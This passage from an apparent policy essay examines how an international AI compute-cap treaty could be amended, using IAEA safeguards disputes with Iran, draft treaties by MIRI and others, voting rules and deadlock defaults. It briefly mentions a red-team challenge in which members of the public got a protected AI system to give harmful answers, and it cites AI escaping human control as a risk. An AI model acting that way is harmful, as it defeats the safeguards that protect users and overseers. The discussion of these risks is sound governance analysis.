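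By 2005 this looked unwise, since the agency was relying on a state's word that there was nothing to inspect. That September, the Board revised the protocol's standard text. States now had to provide an initial report and give early notice of any decision to build a nuclear facility, and inspectors regained the right to visit. A state with an existing or planned facility no longer qualified for a protocol. The Board could refuse to approve new protocols on the old terms, but it could not rewrite those already in force, so it had to ask each state to amend its own.

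Many states were slow to reply. The IAEA's *Amendment to Small Quantities Protocols* (2023) lists the date of each letter and each acceptance. Costa Rica took just over four months, while Benin took almost fourteen years and Cabo Verde almost seventeen. Barbados, which received its letter in September 2020, had not amended its protocol by May 2023.

In March 2009, more than 60 states still had protocols with the old text in operation. By 2024 the number had fallen to 15, according to the IAEA. The IAEA later reported that six states had amended or rescinded old protocols in the year to June 2025, and that 86 states then had protocols with the revised text.

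Most of the delay was probably due to neglect rather than opposition, because a ministry in a country with no reactors has more pressing work. But the old text could still matter. Saudi Arabia obtained the Board's approval for its protocol in June 2005, three months before the revision, and asked to rescind it only in 2024, when it was already building a research reactor. Similarly, a country with a few hundred AI chips may see no reason to update its agreement, and a company may then build a large data centre there within two years. An AI treaty could avoid this by giving every exemption an expiry date, so that a state that did nothing would fall under the current rules.

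### Can a state take back its acceptance?

On 24 March 2007 the Security Council tightened sanctions on Iran in resolution 1747. In response, Iran's cabinet decided to stop reporting new plants at the start of construction, according to Iran Watch's *IAEO* (2007). On 29 March Iran told the IAEA that it had "suspended" the modified Code 3.1 and would go back to the 180-day rule of 1976.

Iran argued mainly that its parliament had never ratified the modified code. On this view, the government had agreed in 2003 to apply the new rule but had not bound the country to it permanently. An Iranian official later called the code "merely a suggestion", according to South Asian Voices' *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1*. The lawyer Dan Joyner gave Iran's position some outside support by arguing that subsidiary arrangements might have no binding force at all, while Acton regarded them as essentially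 contracts, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010).

The IAEA answered in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions* (2007) that, under Article 39 of Iran's agreement, the two sides can change subsidiary arrangements only if both agree. It added that the agreement contains no mechanism for suspending them.

Acton pointed out that Iran's parliament had not ratified the original subsidiary arrangements either. If ratification were necessary, the 1976 rule to which Iran claimed to be returning would have been as invalid as the new one. Iran also regularly changed its arrangements without submitting the changes to parliament. A week before suspending the code, it had agreed to a new inspection plan for Natanz that included unannounced visits, and inspectors made the first of these 52 days later.

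The agency seems to have the better case on whether Iran could withdraw its acceptance, because an agreement that either side may change by letter is useful only if the other side can rely on the letters. The consequences of the violation are harder to settle. In the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), the agency's lawyer told the Board that Iran's conduct was inconsistent with the subsidiary arrangements. But the main agreement required information only "as early as possible", and the agency had accepted the 180-day rule as satisfying that phrase for about two decades. The lawyer therefore found it "difficult to conclude" that returning to that rule was, in itself, a breach of the safeguards agreement. More than 60 states with old small quantities protocols were also not yet bound by a rule similar to the new deadline, which made it awkward to treat that deadline as the only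 possible reading of the phrase.

But the main agreement also requires the subsidiary arrangements to set the deadline, so a state that ignores an agreed deadline is arguably ignoring the clause that calls for one. The agency has since taken a firmer line, and in 2026 it described Iran's failure to apply the modified code as contrary to the safeguards agreement. It was firm from the start about a related refusal, when Iran barred inspectors from a heavy-water reactor under construction at Arak, arguing that a visit was premature under the old code. The legal adviser found that this refusal did conflict with the main agreement, because Code 3.1 governs when a state hands over a design, not when inspectors may check it.

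The argument had practical consequences in September 2009, when Iran told the agency about a second enrichment plant, near the city of Qom. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad called the plant perfectly legal. Iran could say it had reported the plant on time under the 180-day rule, but under the modified code the report was years late. The United States also claimed that construction had begun before March 2007, while Iran, by its own account, was still applying the modified code. The IAEA's director-general said Iran had broken its obligations.

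The Security Council could settle the matter, unlike the Board, because the council's binding orders do not depend on the target's consent. Its resolution 1929 of 2010 ordered Iran to apply the modified code. The order lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal and returned with other sanctions in September 2025, although Iran, Russia and China reject its return as invalid.

If an AI treaty relied on such arrangements, a few sentences in it could prevent much of the dispute. The treaty should state that the arrangements are binding, that neither side may suspend them alone, and that violating them violates the treaty. It should also specify which official can accept a change. Otherwise, a later government will be tempted to argue that its predecessor lacked the authority to accept the change.

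### Iran's cooperation in late 2026

Iran applied the modified code again under the 2015 deal but stopped on 23 February 2021. That month it also stopped applying its additional protocol, which it had signed in 2003 and applied provisionally for two periods but never ratified. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the director-general's report of 4 June, describes Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement that is not applying the modified code. As a result, the agency has received no early designs for the reactors that Iran has publicly announced.

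By then the disagreement over Code 3.1 was a small part of a much larger breakdown. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

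In November 2026, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The model agreement requires a state to provide a facility's geographic location as part of its design information. If Iran had been following the modified code, the agency should have learned where the plant was soon after Iran decided to build it, well before it was bombed.

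In July 2025 Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The director-general replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The model agreement has no procedure for inspecting a facility that another country has bombed, so Iran and the agency negotiated one in Cairo that September. The director-general told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding fuller reports on Iran, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

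Further American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026 and halted inspections again. Since then, Iran is known to have admitted inspectors only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September. Since June 2025, the agency has been unable to check 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. It normally verifies such material every month, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

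In its resolution of 10 June 2026, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the Board stressed that Iran could not amend or suspend its agreement on its own and had a legal obligation to apply the modified code. The resolution passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China voted against and can veto any new measures in the council. The two countries and Iran issued a joint statement saying the decision "lacks a legal basis" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

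Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit but will not discuss them while the United States threatens more attacks. At the November Board meeting, its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the interruption confused the victim with the aggressor (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026).

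Iran's complaint about the attacks has some merit, because IAEA members have resolved that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. But the attacks do not explain why Iran abandoned the modified code in 2007 and again in 2021, when its plants were not being bombed. Still, better drafting of Code 3.1 would not have got inspectors into Isfahan during a war. Governments may also see large AI data centres as military targets, so an AI treaty should set out in advance how inspections resume after an attack.

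### One vote or many agreements

A change to nuclear safeguards can take effect at different times for different states, whereas a change to the chemical schedules takes effect for every party at once, as the Novichok listing did. A willing government could accept the modified Code 3.1 within weeks of the Board's decision in 1992, without waiting for a conference or for slower governments. Iran took eleven years to accept it, applied it for four and then stopped.

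Separate agreements have advantages where conditions differ from place to place. The inspection plan for Natanz suited an enrichment plant with thousands of centrifuges and would have served no purpose in Costa Rica. AI data centres also differ in chips, layout and ownership, so an agency would need to agree with each host country on where to put monitoring equipment and how to protect trade secrets. Letters are a sensible way to make and update such arrangements.

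They would be a poor way to change a compute cap, because the states least willing to tighten it would keep the old figure longest. The nuclear regime can work despite some unevenness because its central prohibition is the same for every non-nuclear-weapon state, however old that state's inspection rules are. An AI treaty could copy that division by changing the cap for everyone at once and leaving the arrangements for each site to the agency and the host state.

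Even site arrangements need not depend entirely on the host's goodwill. The treaty could make any new standard text approved by the executive council apply to every state after 90 days, unless a state shows that the text does not fit a particular facility. Arbitrators would then decide within a fixed time.

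## Choosing who decides and by what vote

If a revision can bind a state against its will, governments will care a lot about which body adopts it and how that body votes. This is especially true for AI, because there is no agreement on where to set a compute cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only four name a figure. Those four would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, so a body free to move the cap within that range could raise or lower it by a factor of up to a thousand.

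No agency has this power over AI yet, but several draft treaties assign it. Two drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a good comparison because they share much of their wording but give the power to very different bodies. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty's drafters describe themselves as "not policymakers" and not well versed in international law. The other draft, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, initially puts the United States and China in charge.

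| | Book's draft | US–China draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | 15 states | United States and China, at first |
| Vetoes | None | One for each member |
| Ordinary technical change | Staff propose it and a council majority approves it | Unclear: staff either make it, subject to a veto, or propose it for approval |
| Urgent change | Director-general acts alone for 30 days | Director-general acts alone for 30 days |
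| Keeping an urgent change | Council majority | Both members |
| Amending the articles | Every party accepts, or the council recommends the change and no party rejects it within 90 days | Both council members agree |
| Body of all parties | Conference, at least once a year | Review conference every three years, with no stated power to decide |

### Fifteen members and no veto

The council in the book's draft closely resembles the UN Security Council. It has the same five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) and ten others that serve two-year terms, but no member has a veto. The staff need the council's approval to change a technical definition, including a compute threshold. The council first seeks consensus. If it has not reached it within 24 hours, it votes, and the change passes with a majority of the members "present and voting".

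A quorum is two-thirds of the members, or 10 of the 15. If exactly ten attend and all vote, six votes are enough to bind every party. In a treaty with as many parties as the Chemical Weapons Convention, those six would be 3% of the parties. All six could be elected members, because the ten elected members are enough for a quorum.

The number can fall further. Organisations that count members "present and voting" usually ignore abstentions, and the draft sets no other rule.

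| Members present | Abstentions | Votes cast | Votes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The last case is absurd and unlikely in a real council, but four votes for a lower cap is quite conceivable if several governments prefer not to take sides.

This rule also makes a boycott risky. If the five permanent members attend and vote against a lower cap, its supporters need eight of the ten elected members. If the five stay away, the supporters need only six. But if a sixth state joins the boycott, only nine members remain, too few for the council to decide anything. Six governments could therefore end an emergency order by staying away and preventing the vote to keep it.

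A drafter can avoid all this by defining the required majority as a share of all members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, two-thirds of all council members, or 28 of 41, must support a recommendation to change an annex. On a council of 15, the same rule would require ten votes, and a simple majority of all members would require eight.

The permanent members of the Security Council would probably not give up their vetoes. The book's draft treaty has no vetoes because its voting rules come from the IAEA's Board of Governors, which outvoted Russia and China in September 2026 when it reported Iran to the Security Council. But that vote imposed no new duty on Russia or China. Governments find it much easier to lose a vote about another state's conduct than about their own, and the draft's council could make the permanent members stop training runs in their own countries.

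In this draft, the conference has no vote on the compute thresholds. It revises the annexes when the council recommends a change, but the thresholds are in Article IV, so the council can change them without the conference. Moving them to an annex, which would be sensible for other reasons, would give the conference a vote. The draft would then need to specify what majority the conference requires and how it could meet quickly. The drafters would also have to reconcile two voting rules, since letting one medical project exceed the cap requires a two-thirds vote of the council, while raising the cap for everyone requires only a simple majority.

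The book's annotations explain why the council is so broad. The five permanent members have seats because they were the original nuclear-weapon states, and the drafters believe the NPT would probably have failed without them. Other countries have seats because the draft illustrates what might work if leaders around the world recognised the danger. The drafters concede that a central agency requires a lot of trust and that some governments may doubt its independence from its strongest members. They mention a treaty between the United States and China as an alternative.

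### Two members, each with a veto

Scher and colleagues, who wrote that alternative, argue that no AI agreement can work without the two countries that lead the field, and that a treaty can adapt faster if fewer states have to approve each change. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a joint pause without other countries might last a couple of years. These estimates support giving the two countries the first seats, but also imply that they would soon need everyone else's cooperation.

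The council may grow to include other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", but MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a restatement of the proposal from May 2026, describes the members as "initially and perhaps ultimately" those two countries.

Adding members to a council that decides by consensus calls for caution, because each new member brings another veto. Suppose each member independently supports nine out of ten proposed changes. Two members would both support 81% of the proposals (0.9²), five would all support 59%, and fifteen would all support only 21%. A majority of the fifteen would support practically every proposal. Governments don't decide independently, and allies often vote together, so the true decline would probably be less steep. Even so, a council that requires consensus has to stay small if it is to act often.

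Parties outside the council have some influence under this draft. Each sends a representative to the division that classifies restricted research, and the council may invite selected states to join its discussions as non-voting participants. Only council members pay for the agency's regular budget, so other countries avoid the expense but lack the influence that comes with paying.

### Thirty days of emergency power

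Both drafts let the director-general immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that states must declare, and the boundary of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Suppose a company publishes a training method that needs much less compute, and the director-general lowers the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. Under the book's draft, eight votes on a full council would keep the lower cap in place. Under the US–China draft, a refusal by either the United States or China would restore the old cap after 30 days. A developer who expected that refusal could wait a month and then train under the old cap.

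In both drafts, Article III gives the director-general the emergency power and does not stop them from reissuing an order that has lapsed. The council's main remedy would be dismissal, which takes a two-thirds vote in the book's draft and the agreement of both members in the US–China draft. Under the US–China draft, either government could therefore protect a director-general whose orders it liked. The two governments must also agree on each new appointment. If they couldn't, the post would fall vacant and nobody would hold the emergency power, because Article III provides no deputy.

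### Gaps in the US–China draft

The director-general could use the emergency power to widen the ban on restricted research immediately, but the ordinary power to propose changes does not cover restricted research, so there would be no clear way to propose the same change outside a crisis. This gap could tempt the director-general to call every change to the ban urgent. The book's draft includes restricted research in the ordinary power, so the omission may be a mistake.

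If a company found a way to fool the monitoring equipment, the director-general could not use the emergency power to order a different kind. Article VII makes this gap less serious by requiring operators to switch off any chips that inspectors can't adequately verify.

The draft is also unclear about whether the council must approve a change or merely refrain from vetoing it. Article III has the staff propose changes, and the council needs consensus for any "proactive" decision. But Articles IV and XIV let the staff make changes themselves, subject to a veto. The two rules give different results when a government doesn't respond:

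| United States | China | If the council must approve | If a member must veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Change stands | Change stands |
| Approves | No response | Change fails | Change stands |
| No response | No response | Change fails | Change stands |
| Approves | Refuses | Change fails | Change fails |

MIRI's later summary suggests that an ordinary change stands unless a member vetoes it, whereas an emergency change needs approval to continue after 30 days. On this reading, making a permanent change the ordinary way takes less consent than extending a temporary one. That makes some sense if members can study ordinary changes beforehand, but the draft doesn't require the staff to give them notice.

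It also sets no deadline for a veto, so a new government could strike down a threshold that its predecessor had accepted for years. The text is also unclear about whether a member can veto an emergency order during its first 30 days. Each member has a general veto over the staff's decisions, but the emergency clause says that emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days". A real treaty should give members a fixed time to veto an ordinary change and specify whether they can veto an emergency order before it expires.

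Article XIV is a more serious problem. It lets the council amend any article of the treaty, including the purpose clause and Article XIV itself, and the amendment binds every party as soon as the United States and China agree. The council must send the proposal and its reasons to the other parties. They can recommend amendments of their own, but the council may ignore their recommendations.

International law permits this, but even the Montreal Protocol's adjustments are much narrower and give every party a vote. Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule as a protection against short-term pressure to weaken the treaty. The rule does prevent either power from weakening the treaty alone, but it would not stop the two from agreeing to exempt their own military data centres while everyone else's remained under inspection.

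The book's draft has the opposite weakness, because any one of the 193 parties can defeat an amendment by rejecting it within 90 days, even if the council and every other party support it. A better rule for the main text might require both major powers to agree and two-thirds of the other parties to ratify.

### Leaving the decision to a conference or to experts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a yearly conference in Geneva to review the compute thresholds. The treaty would enter into force after two ratifications, so the first conference could be very small. Miotti acknowledges that the thresholds will need updating, but none of the treaty's fourteen articles sets a voting rule or an amendment procedure. The conference seems able only to "discuss possible changes". Without an amendment procedure, the Vienna Convention's default would apply,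 and a lower cap would bind only the states that accepted it. *Taking control* (2023), a related plan, also has states meet yearly to discuss changing the threshold.

Miotti's treaty gives the power to adjust the thresholds to a future agency, and the parties promise to negotiate in good faith to create it. Postponing that difficult negotiation could help states sign sooner. But they would probably need a second treaty to create the agency, and until it existed nobody would have clear authority to change the thresholds.

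Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would leave the decision to experts. A network of national AI safety institutes would set and revise the compute threshold above which developers must submit their models for testing. The network would also decide how to calculate the threshold. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure development paused.

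The British and American institutes have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. But the proposal sets no rule for what happens when institutes disagree. The institutes are also national bodies, not an independent international secretariat, and security rules may limit each one to testing models developed in its own country. In that case, American officials would judge American models and other countries would have to trust the result. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty needs China, but the institutes they list are in Western countries, Japan and Singapore.

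Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, explains why governments might resist an expert council even if they trusted its knowledge. A government may worry more about unemployment than about AI escaping human control, or accept more risk than the experts would. If the council can overrule it on these matters, the government will see a loss of sovereignty and may refuse to join. Finke was discussing when to relax limits, but the objection applies equally to tightening them. As one remedy, he considers asking the experts narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved particular safety problems from an agreed list. For a compute cap, experts could measure how far training efficiency had improved and leave governments to decide how much risk to accept.

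### Speed, consent and equal voice

A small council is good at reaching decisions that its members will obey. If the United States and China both approve a lower cap, the governments that control most of the world's advanced AI development have agreed to it, and they can decide in a day. A council of two could also restrict a dangerous training technique without first describing it to 190 governments, any of which might leak it.

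But some countries outside the council would have considerable leverage. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to make them. The Netherlands would have no vote on the US–China council. Taiwan couldn't easily join the treaty, so both drafts suggest that it follow the rules through a separate arrangement, as it does with nuclear safeguards.

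A full conference gives a vote to every state bound by the result. This could help attract members, which matters for a cap that fails if developers can move to a country that refuses to join. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that no country in the "Global Majority", roughly the developing world, had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention by July 2025. Five Latin American countries had helped negotiate it. They may have had many reasons not to sign, but taking part in the negotiations was evidently not enough to persuade them. A continuing vote on revisions might give such countries a stronger reason to join.

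The danger is that states with few AI chips could outvote those that own nearly all of them. In a conference of 193 parties, a two-thirds majority is 129 votes, which could be reached even if every country with a large AI industry voted against. Experience at the OPCW is somewhat reassuring, since Russia and China lost the 2019 budget vote by a wide margin and stayed in the organisation. But that vote did not require them to give up a technology they considered essential to their security. If a conference imposed a cap on the United States and China, one or both might leave the treaty.

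Expert staff can act fastest and are the most likely to notice when a threshold is out of date. Domestic laws such as the EU's AI Act already give officials comparable powers. A legislature can overrule those officials by changing the law, but a parliament could not overrule an international agency this way. Staff are therefore best suited to setting test methods and measurements and issuing brief emergency orders. A lasting change to the cap requires a judgement about risk, and elected governments should be accountable for that judgement.

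### Weighted votes and double majorities

Drafters can give some states more votes than others, as a middle option between one vote per state and a veto for the strongest. The International Monetary Fund does this mainly according to members' financial contributions. Its most important decisions require 85% of the total vote. The United States has about 16.5%, so it is the only member that can block them alone.

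If a decision needs a share T of the total vote, a state can block it alone when its own share is greater than 1 − T. Suppose an AI treaty weights votes by the computing power in each country's data centres. State A has 50% of the votes, state B has 20% and all the others together have 30%. If a revision needs 60%, A can block it alone but B can't. B gains a veto only if the requirement rises above 80%, and then a group of small states with 20% between them could also block a revision.

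If votes were weighted by the AI computing power each state hosts, China would probably regard the rule as an American veto, because the United States hosts far more than China does. The rule would also reward states for building more data centres, even though the treaty is meant to restrain AI. A drafter could freeze the weights when the treaty enters into force, but they would gradually stop reflecting who had the computing power. A small country that hosted American data centres could also gain influence similar to that of Panama and Liberia under MARPOL. That treaty's veto is based on merchant tonnage, which gives those countries great weight because many foreign shipowners register their vessels there.

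A double majority avoids most of these problems by requiring a majority in each of two groups. The Montreal Protocol does this with developing countries and the rest, while an AI treaty might separate countries with large AI industries from the others. Suppose the first group had 12 parties, the second had 78, and all of them voted. If the treaty also required two-thirds of all votes, a lower cap would need 60 votes, including at least 7 from the first group and 40 from the second. The second group could supply 60 votes by itself but would still need 7 from the first group to impose the cap.

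This protects each group but not its individual members, so seven of the 12 could still outvote the United States and China. A smaller group would give them more protection, as at the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its 36-member council divides into chambers, some with only four states, and a majority in any chamber can block a decision. Industrialised countries obtained this rule in 1994 after rejecting the original terms for seabed mining. The United States has still not joined, which suggests that a favourable voting rule may not be enough to persuade a great power to join.

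An AI treaty could put the United States and China in a chamber of two, where the wording of the voting rule would determine whether each had a veto. If a majority had to *approve* a revision, both would have to vote for it, so either could block it. If a revision failed only when a majority *opposed* it, they could block it only together. The second rule is a reasonable compromise, since a country that was outvoted would at least know that its main rival had not opposed the same limit. But each would worry about being outvoted, and a government that expected to have fewer allies on the council would probably hold out for a veto.

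A treaty can use different procedures for different decisions. The book's annotations suggest choosing the procedure for each definition by how much it matters and how quickly it might need to change. The staff could update test methods on their own. A small council that included the United States and China could decide within days whether to extend an emergency order, and the conference could decide by double majority whether to make the lower cap permanent. The extended order would have to last until the conference could meet, and that meeting could not happen within 30 days unless the treaty provided for special sessions.

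## Tightening, loosening and ending the rules

A treaty that lets an agency lower a compute cap also has to provide for raising it. Governments may discover that they set the cap too low, or researchers may solve the safety problems that justified it. The simplest design uses the same procedure for both. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, the United States and China can each block a lower cap as easily as a higher one.

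Using the same procedure to tighten and loosen a cap favours governments that want it looser, because a fixed cap allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient. Governments that want to keep the original strictness have to win repeated votes to lower the cap, while the others only have to block each revision.

A cap that is too low for a year delays useful models, but one that is too high may allow a dangerous model that nobody can recall. This is a good reason to make tightening easier than loosening. A council of 15 might need eight votes to lower the cap and twelve to raise it, so any four members could block an increase.

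Because such a rule makes the cap easier to lower than to raise, a government may expect the cap only to fall and refuse to join. The council could also lower the cap because of a false alarm and then lack the twelve votes to raise it again. The treaty could therefore make any reduction that passes with fewer than twelve votes expire after a year unless twelve members confirm it.

A drafter would also need to define loosening. Adding a technique to the list of approved training methods clearly loosens the rules, but a new way of counting operations may tighten the cap for one company and loosen it for another. A workable test is whether a revision permits anything that the current rules forbid.

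### What happens when governments deadlock

If no revision can pass, the treaty's default determines which rule applies. The default would matter if, for example, the agency had provisionally lowered the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP and governments couldn't agree on a permanent figure.

| Default | Cap after the deadlock | Who gains by refusing to compromise |
|---|---|---|
| The old rule stays | 10²⁴ FLOP | States that want the looser cap |
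| The new rule stays | 10²³ FLOP | States that want the stricter cap |
| The rule lapses | None | States that want no cap |

Scher and colleagues keep the old rule whenever the council is deadlocked. Governments find this default the easiest to accept because a deadlock never brings them new duties. But it lets a compute cap weaken as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a three-year deadlock makes the cap 27 times as loose in effect.

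If the provisional rule stays in force until states agree on a replacement, the pressure to negotiate falls on those that want the old figure back. But if a director-general can lower the cap alone, a minority of governments can then make the reduction permanent by refusing to agree to anything else. This default is safer if a council of states has already approved the provisional figure.

The third default recently ended New START, the treaty that set the last limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons. It ran for ten years and could be extended by no more than five. The two governments extended it in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that the two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years. Russia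 proposed that both sides respect the old limits for one more year, and in the spring it was still urging Washington to consider this, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

An expiry date forces powerful states to negotiate. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), required the parties to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. The nuclear powers badly wanted an indefinite extension. UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference* explains that other states used this in 1995 to obtain a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. The indefinite extension removed that leverage. In 2000 the nuclear powers accepted thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, but by 2005 several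 had disavowed them. Another expiry date might not have made them keep their word, but they would have needed the other parties to agree to another extension.

A treaty could avoid some of these problems with a default that changes over time. The cap might fall by a factor of three each year unless the parties vote for a different figure. After three years, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be about 3.7 × 10²². If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, the cap would be 37 times as loose as at the start, compared with 1,000 times for a fixed cap. If efficiency had only doubled each year, the cap would be about three times as strict as intended, and the parties could vote to raise it.

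### Conditions for relaxing a cap

Drafters have written much more about imposing limits on AI than about ending them. Finke considers how to end a cap like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed and that no party can remotely shut down another's chips. A violator would then mainly risk its reputation, so governments are unlikely to comply for long unless they can see an acceptable way out.

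Finke first surveys earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None specifies a goal that, once achieved, would end the treaty. Their rules on ending deal mainly with states that want to leave early. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and their guns, had a minimum term of about 14 years. After that, any party could end it for all parties with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936.

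He then judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- *Accuracy* is how well a condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper.
- *Verifiability* is whether every party can tell that the condition has been met.
- *Sovereignty* is whether a government keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
- *Precedent* is whether similar conditions have worked before.

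Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He grades seven options:

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
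| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but the date is unrelated to the level of risk. Developers who expected the cap to end could prepare large training runs in advance. If the cap instead ended when a global project started, the project might never start, and any state whose participation the treaty required could keep the cap in place by staying out.

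The medium grade for the accuracy of an incident-free record seems too high. Incidents under a cap would mostly involve models weaker than those it forbids, so a lack of incidents would reveal little about what stronger models might do. Finke adds that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately. One database he cites lists 370 incidents in 2025, with 211 attributed to malicious actors.

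Progress in preparedness, the only option with high accuracy, covers safety research and society's ability to cope with shocks such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment. It is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result as sufficient would have raised the cap because of a defence that soon failed.

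### Asking experts when to relax it

A council of experts could judge preparedness instead of a fixed test. In the broadest version Finke considers, the council would estimate the chance of a catastrophe, such as human extinction within 25 years, with and without the agreement. The limits would presumably end once they no longer reduced that chance by much, although Finke's wording reverses the comparison.

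Suppose the council estimated 3% with the agreement and 4% without it. Knowing how neural networks work doesn't settle whether a reduction of one percentage point is worth the economic growth the cap prevents. Governments could reasonably reject the council's answer for the same reasons they might resist letting experts set the cap. Narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove mathematically that a system meets a safety requirement, are easier to answer, but Finke does not consider any of his examples sufficient alone.

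The experts might also fail to agree. Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese specialists would currently produce contradictory answers and no clear majority. A council of similar specialists could deadlock, and the treaty's default would then apply. A better arrangement would require a favourable finding from the experts before governments could vote to raise the cap. Companies that wanted a higher cap would then have to persuade both the experts and the governments.

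Finke's own recommendation also leaves the final decision with governments. The cap would apply from the start of a five-year agreement. During that time the parties would create an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

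The model is the 1985 ozone convention, which committed governments to research before they knew what limits to adopt. Finke instead sets the limits first and the conditions for relaxing them later, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. The delay would let the organisation observe how the cap affects safety research before proposing anything.

The plan's weakness is that the cap ends unless the parties agree to extend it, so a government that wants it to end can reject both the conditions and the extension. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could approve the conditions if unanimity looks unlikely, and the same group could be given power over the extension. The parties would also need a way to lower the cap during the first five years, because if efficiency triples each year, an unchanged cap would be 243 times as loose by the end of that period.

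Scher and colleagues prefer an agreement of unlimited duration. They doubt that five years would be enough to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. One possible condition they give for lifting the limits is a research field that has a record of solving such problems over several years. They leave the details open, so a government signing their draft would not know what it had to achieve to get the limits lifted.

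### Scheduled reviews

Scher and colleagues modelled their three-yearly review conference on the NPT's reviews, and they say even three years may be too long for AI. The NPT's parties have held eleven reviews since 1975.

Five of the eleven review conferences produced an agreed outcome, and most of those needed some flexibility about what the parties had to agree on. As UNIDIR recounts, the parties attached reservations to the 1975 document and recorded their disagreement over a nuclear test ban in the 1985 one. In 1995 they adopted separate decisions without an overall document. Only the 2000 conference agreed on both a full review of the past and a plan for the future. In 2010 the parties accepted a 64-point action plan but did not agree on the account of the previous five years, which was the conference president's own.

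The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreement. Flatoff and Kimball report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, had cut the draft from 13 pages to eight, and the nuclear powers had removed most of its specific disarmament commitments. Viet saw that there was still no consensus and did not put the draft forward. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving the reviews, according to Chatham House.

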